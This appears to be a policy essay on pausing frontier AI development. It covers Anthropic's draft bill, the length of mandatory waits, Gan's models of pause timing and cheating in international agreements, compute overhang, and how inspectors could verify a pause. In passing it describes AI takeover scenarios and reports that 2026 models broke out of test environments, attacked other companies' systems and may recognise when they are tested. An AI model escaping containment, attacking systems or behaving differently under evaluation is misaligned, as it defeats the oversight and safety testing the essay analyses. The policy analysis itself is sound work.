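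Anthropic has proposed a much weaker regulator. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. Under the bill, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt to a model, and it would have had to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The blog sees the contrast with the essay as a sign that the company tells the public one thing and Congress another. Anthropic's views may have changed in six weeks, but given the draft, it is reasonable to wait for a bill before giving the company much credit for the essay.

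The draft would have answered Le Pogam's objection fairly well, because the official would have needed a judge's approval to use the switch. But it would have been useless for extending a routine wait, because testers who have had a new model for 60 days may have good reasons to want another 30 without being able to prove that a disaster is imminent.

Critics also suspect that Amodei's rules would protect Anthropic from competitors. Hot Air argues that the outside evaluators would come from a network of people and organisations tied to Anthropic by money, friendship or marriage. Congress could prevent many of these conflicts of interest by barring evaluators who have financial or family ties to any AI company. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just sold $81 billion of shares can afford tests, evaluators and waits much more easily than a smaller one trying to reach the frontier.

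That is a fair criticism of the tests and the evaluators, but a weak argument against the wait. A company behind the frontier could catch up while the leader waited, unless the law made both wait. If Congress adapted Wang's rule to exempt models that only matched those already in use, the wait would mainly delay the leading companies.

### Whether the wait is long enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's offer is hopelessly small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. He had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he changed that figure to 85.

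Häggström considers a case in which AI, once it can improve itself, needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter if researchers kept working with the previous model during each wait, and Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day rule would cause a delay of less than half those 84 days.

Anthropic did not present 14 days as sufficient, and a company that waits alone will be reluctant to wait for long. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A rule that binds only Anthropic could even move the lead to a company that does not wait. This is a good argument for a law, but it does not make a 14-day delay more useful in the meantime. The experiment is mainly valuable because Anthropic can learn how to define the end of training, log the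 use of a model and judge the exempt work. It would have to publish what it learns for anyone else to benefit.

A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to American companies but not to Chinese ones. Amodei believes that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, so a four-month delay would use up between a third and two thirds of the lead if Chinese companies kept the same pace. They would probably slow down, because they learn a lot from American models. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped completely, China would take about a year to catch up, though the present gap is only four to eight months. A 60-day wait therefore seems acceptable.

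*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has predicted that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. His proposal amounts to a moratorium. If he is right, a company that waits 60 days and then uses the model whatever the tests show will gain very little. The wait could still help if the tests revealed the danger and someone had the power to keep the model out of use. For anyone who shares his fears, the power to extend the wait matters more than whether it is initially set at 60 or 90 days.

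## When to begin a pause and how long to make it

A pause in AI development has to last long enough for researchers to make later models safer, but end before a rival overtakes the country that paused. If safety research is slow, a rival may overtake that country before the pause has done enough good.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated both limits in two papers in November 2026. He took many of his inputs from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month transition to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of a takeover. Those inputs are one group's judgements, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10%. His results help show what the timing of a pause depends on, but a government cannot use them to determine how many months to wait.

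### Three checks on a pause

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a government that promises that the danger from AI will never exceed a set ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up.

He measures danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Some of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one whose behaviour nobody knows. A pause removes only the hazard from training. The existing model stays dangerous, though less so as researchers learn to control it.

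The checks use these symbols:

- *t* is the month in which the pause starts.
- *δ* is the length of the pause in months.
- *L* is the longest delay allowed, here 12 months.
- *c* is the ceiling on the hazard.
- *λ* is the hazard at each point if development never pauses.
- *w* is the hazard from the existing model alone when the pause starts.
- *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in each month of the pause, on a scale where a pause of *δ* months multiplies every later hazard by e^(−*mδ*).

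A pause keeps both promises if it passes three checks:

1. Before month *t*, *λ* has never exceeded *c*. A later pause cannot undo a breach.
2. When the pause starts, *w* is no higher than *c*. The hazard then stays below the ceiling for the whole pause, because it falls as researchers learn.
3. The pause is long enough to keep every later hazard at or below *c*, and *δ* is no longer than *L*.

If everything researchers learn stays useful for stronger models, the shortest pause that satisfies the third check is:

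shortest pause = ln(highest later *λ* ÷ *c*) ÷ *m*

Suppose the pause starts at once, so *t* is 0, and the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies. The pause passes the first check because there is no earlier period in which a breach could have happened. It passes the second because the existing model's hazard is 0.00235 a month, about a twentieth of the ceiling. But without a pause, the hazard would reach 1.20 a month by the end of the 18 months, which means about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. To meet the ceiling, it has to fall by a factor of about 24.4, which has a natural logarithm of 3.19. If the companies move the computing power they used for capability research into safety research, *m* is about 0.186. Dividing 3.19 by 0.186 gives 17.2 months, more than the 12 allowed, so the pause fails.

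The government could relax the ceiling to about 0.13 a month, which a 12-month pause would just satisfy. Gan suggests that it could keep the stricter ceiling if companies continued the extra safety research after development restarts. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training new models. After a year's pause, a company has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of it instead of half and use the rest for safety research. If it also spent the whole pause on safety research, it can keep both promises, provided the research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes.

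This would be expensive, because customers would get no computing power for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough, and the company could then give customers 39% of its computing power. If it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule would allow both promises to be kept.

Nobody has measured how much researchers learn during such a pause, so a government that announces the length beforehand is guessing at the most important number. It would be more honest to announce a maximum length and say what will happen if researchers have not learned enough by the end.

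### A rival that does not stop

The 12-month limit is longer than China's present lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) attributes the difference to how a follower makes progress. In the paper's scenario, a country six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and methods. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the gap. A follower that relied on its own research would close it sooner.

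A rival that keeps racing can also reverse the ranking of domestic rules. In Gan's simulation, a ceiling on risk, which the AI Futures Project prefers, lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. Making companies use older models for AI research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its models are already dangerous, which gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous ones. The global risk falls to 41% if the leader instead spreads the delay over the whole period, devoting 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety.

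An agreement to pause together avoids the problem of falling behind. A mutual pause can also last longer than a pause by the leader alone, though at 12 months it lowers the risk only slightly more. Gan estimates the global chance of catastrophe at 27% with a 12-month mutual pause and 29% with a 12-month pause by the leader alone (see table).

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until both countries finish |
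|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The first column assumes that whichever country first develops AI that outperforms top experts can make the other country's AI safe too, perhaps by intervening. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause leaves a very high risk. The figures also assume that both countries comply, that safety knowledge keeps its value as models improve, and that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. They all start from the 75% risk in the AI Futures Project's example, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

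### Why an agreement needs early review dates

During a mutual pause neither country trains better models, so the gap between their models stays the same. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power. A follower that starts to cheat late in the pause can therefore catch up faster than one that cheats at the beginning, which gives the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond.

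Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country stands to gain. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 units to each country, a race is worth 1 and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1 unit, as in a race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because its expected value (32% of 1 plus 68% of 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as a mutual pause.

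This standard is low, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, but it becomes harder to meet as the follower's catch-up time shrinks. The last column below, calculated from Gan's figures, shows how quickly, on average, inspectors would have to discover cheating to meet it.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average time to discovery that would deter cheating |
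|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

(The average can be longer than the catch-up time because inspectors need only a 32% chance of success within it.)

Neither country will accept inspections whose burden exceeds the 1.5 units it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the example, the best inspections within that limit take 18 months on average to discover cheating. They are enough to deter cheating until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. After that, the inspections needed to deter cheating would be a greater burden to either side than the agreement is worth.

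Negotiators should therefore schedule the first review well before that point and tighten the inspection standard over time. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met a standard that was adequate at the start, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery.

The date depends on values that Gan chose for illustration. The agreement is workable until about month 32 if inspections cost half as much, but cannot start if they cost twice as much. A two-month delay before the leader can restart makes the date earlier, at month 10.9, while a verified promise to do equal safety research makes it later, at month 25.5. Agreement is harder between similar rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so at the original cost of inspections there would be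 no agreement.

Two of Gan's own checks make the result less certain. He counts a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it, even temporarily. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader and still does not finish first, because the leader restarts at month 36 and moves much faster. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. Gan also replaces the example's mild risks with those from the AI Futures Project's scenario. With those risks, the leader would be too afraid of a race to restart in the first six months, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The agreement works only from month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

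It is more certain that growing computing power makes a long pause harder to police, which is a problem for the longest proposals. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Five years of growth in computing power would leave very little time to respond to cheating. An agreement that long would probably have to limit the supply of new chips as well as the training of new models.

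### Compute overhang

The computing power that accumulates during a pause may also cause trouble when the pause ends. If companies use all of it at once, their models could improve in a sudden jump.

felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against a six-month pause in large training runs, like the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, because it would postpone everything by six months. Society would reach the dangerous stage later but spend no more time there, and perhaps less, because chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause and companies would progress faster afterward. The growing overhang would also make the pause harder to enforce, because more countries and companies would have the means to break it, and each would gain more by doing so.

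Gan tested the effect of an overhang in the least favourable case, where researchers learn nothing during the pause. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points. The existing model is not very dangerous yet, so waiting adds little risk, and afterwards the company passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because by then the company is waiting with a dangerous model.

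This does not settle the argument, because Gan assumes that the danger of training stronger models depends only on how far they advance, not on how fast. People who worry about an overhang usually believe that faster advances are more dangerous. If a company goes through several generations of models in a few weeks, it has no time to notice a fault in one before that model helps to build the next. Gan accepts that catching up after a pause could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed.

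An overhang does harm only if companies use it for capability research, so the rules for restarting matter as much as the pause. Under Gan's schedule, for example, a company restarts with an eighth of its computing power and progresses no faster than it originally planned. felipecalerof would cap the computing power that companies use for research instead of imposing a complete stop, raise the cap gradually and tax research below it. Final training runs use only about a tenth of that computing power, so a limit on those runs alone would leave companies free to keep improving their methods.

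These remedies require someone to enforce limits after the pause, when companies and voters may think the matter is over. A pause with a fixed end date and no rules for restarting is the design most likely to produce a jump.

### Whether safety researchers need newer models

Critics also argue that a pause would force safety researchers to work on outdated models. Researchers learn how to control AI largely by testing their ideas on it, and before 2020 they had no capable general-purpose models to test. If the most important faults appear only in more advanced models, researchers could spend a pause studying the wrong problems.

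One reply is that researchers can still study the newest existing model during a pause in training. This reply was weaker in 2023, when that model was GPT-4. Models in 2026 have broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, so researchers already have serious failures to study. The objection is much stronger against a pause that also stops researchers from modifying existing models, as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

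Gan gives a more general reply by calculating when a 12-month pause would do the most good. Normally the best time is the beginning, when the pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. The beginning is still best even if more advanced models gradually make safety research three times as productive, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer. If, in addition, half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful by the end, the best time to start is month 9.2, when the pause would lower the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 at the beginning.

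Access to better models is a reason to delay a pause only if lessons from today's models transfer poorly to later ones. That is plausible, since a model that can tell when researchers are testing it may need different methods from one that cannot. But on Gan's numbers, a government would gain only three percentage points by waiting for the perfect moment, and it could lose far more by missing that moment.

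### Stopping now or waiting for a critical period

felipecalerof thinks slowdowns should concentrate on what the essay calls a critical window. This is the period when AI is close enough to being dangerous for preparation to be most useful, but not yet seriously dangerous. Researchers can then experiment on models that resemble the ones they fear, and can use capable AI to help them. A government that stops too early spends its months of delay on less useful work and learns nothing about when the window will open. (Time in the window is not automatically useful either, because thieves have longer to steal a dangerous model.)

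People who would stop now, such as Paul Christiano, doubt that there is time to wait. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends preparations rather than an immediate halt, but it gives another reason to act early. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that before developers train a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

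Both sides therefore agree that the critical period is hard to recognise. felipecalerof sees this as a reason to prefer an adjustable slowdown to a pause, which nobody can time precisely. Barnett concludes that governments should not wait for clearer signs.

Gan's three checks show how short the window for starting a pause could be. He takes the case in which late research is more productive and early knowledge fades, which should favour waiting, and limits the hazard to 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause then meets both conditions only if it starts between month 13.5 and month 15.8. If the government starts earlier, researchers will not have learned enough to make the final models safe, and if it starts later, the hazard will already have exceeded the limit. The government would have about ten weeks to recognise the right moment, pass the necessary rules and make every company stop, whereas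 the latest US policy on virus research came more than ten months late.

Starting a pause too early delays the technology's benefits and may let rivals gain ground, but this seems less harmful than starting too late, when a pause may be useless. An early start therefore seems better, as long as the government can extend or repeat the pause. A single short pause long before the dangerous stage could use up the political support for a later one.

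In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to move quickly until AI reaches human-level general ability, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

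The best timing depends on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. Many of them will die of diseases that a superintelligent system might cure, so each year of delay could mean more deaths, and he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and would probably wait longer. In a note at the start of an online copy of the paper, Bostrom says that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise the risk to humanity, and that other important factors would affect the best choice overall. The paper therefore does not make a general case for speed.

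A late pause also needs a margin for error. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months before AI outperforms top experts. After month 16.7, even a pause devoted to safety research raises the risk, because it exposes people to a dangerous model for longer and little development remains for the research to make safer. Developers who planned to move fast and then pause would have to be sure of stopping before month 16.7.

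### What inspectors would have to check

An agreed pause works only if each country can confirm that the other has stopped. Barnett describes what this would require:

- a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model
- the transfer of all large groups of AI chips to monitored data centres
- equipment that can tell whether chips are training a model or merely running one
- records of new chips from the factory onwards
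- limits on research that would make the other rules ineffective
- inspections by other countries.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system, called a "Compute Pause Button". (One of its authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.) Chips would have built-in limits that block large training runs, and a global registry would record who owns each chip. Auditors would then compare the registry with data centres' own records. The paper acknowledges that some of this equipment is not ready to use.

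Inspectors' job is much easier if the pause begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips are enough to run it afterwards. A country also can't prove that it has deleted a model, because developers make many copies during training and even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that trains a dangerous model before pausing will therefore have to police everyone who might run a copy, which is a strong practical argument against waiting until the last moment.

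Barnett thinks the ability to verify a pause is already shrinking. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips to more places. Researchers are learning to train one model across several distant groups of chips, each of which might be too small for inspectors to monitor. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates he cites. After two years, a developer could match a banned model with a ninth of the computing power at the slower rate, or 1/3,600 at the faster rate. A limit on computing power that was strict at the start of a pause could therefore soon permit the models it was meant to prevent.

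Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit on computing power whenever a model achieves a given performance with less of it than before. This would help for a while, but as the limit fell, inspectors would have to monitor smaller groups of chips and eventually ordinary computers. Barnett therefore expects any pause longer than a few months to need restrictions on research too. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the most capable models, but this would achieve much less once AI can do the research by itself.

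Countries may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a partial precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite distrusting each other. If the monitoring equipment proved unreliable, governments could switch the chips off, which inspectors could easily confirm, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI as well.

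Governments can start preparing for a pause before they decide when to begin it. Barnett recommends that they locate existing chips, fund research on monitoring, keep chipmaking equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to cooperate, and exchange information with rivals about their data centres. He also wants new chips to stop working unless their location can be verified. This is among the more urgent measures, because chips sold without this mechanism could remain in use for years, and inspectors would have to find them by other means.
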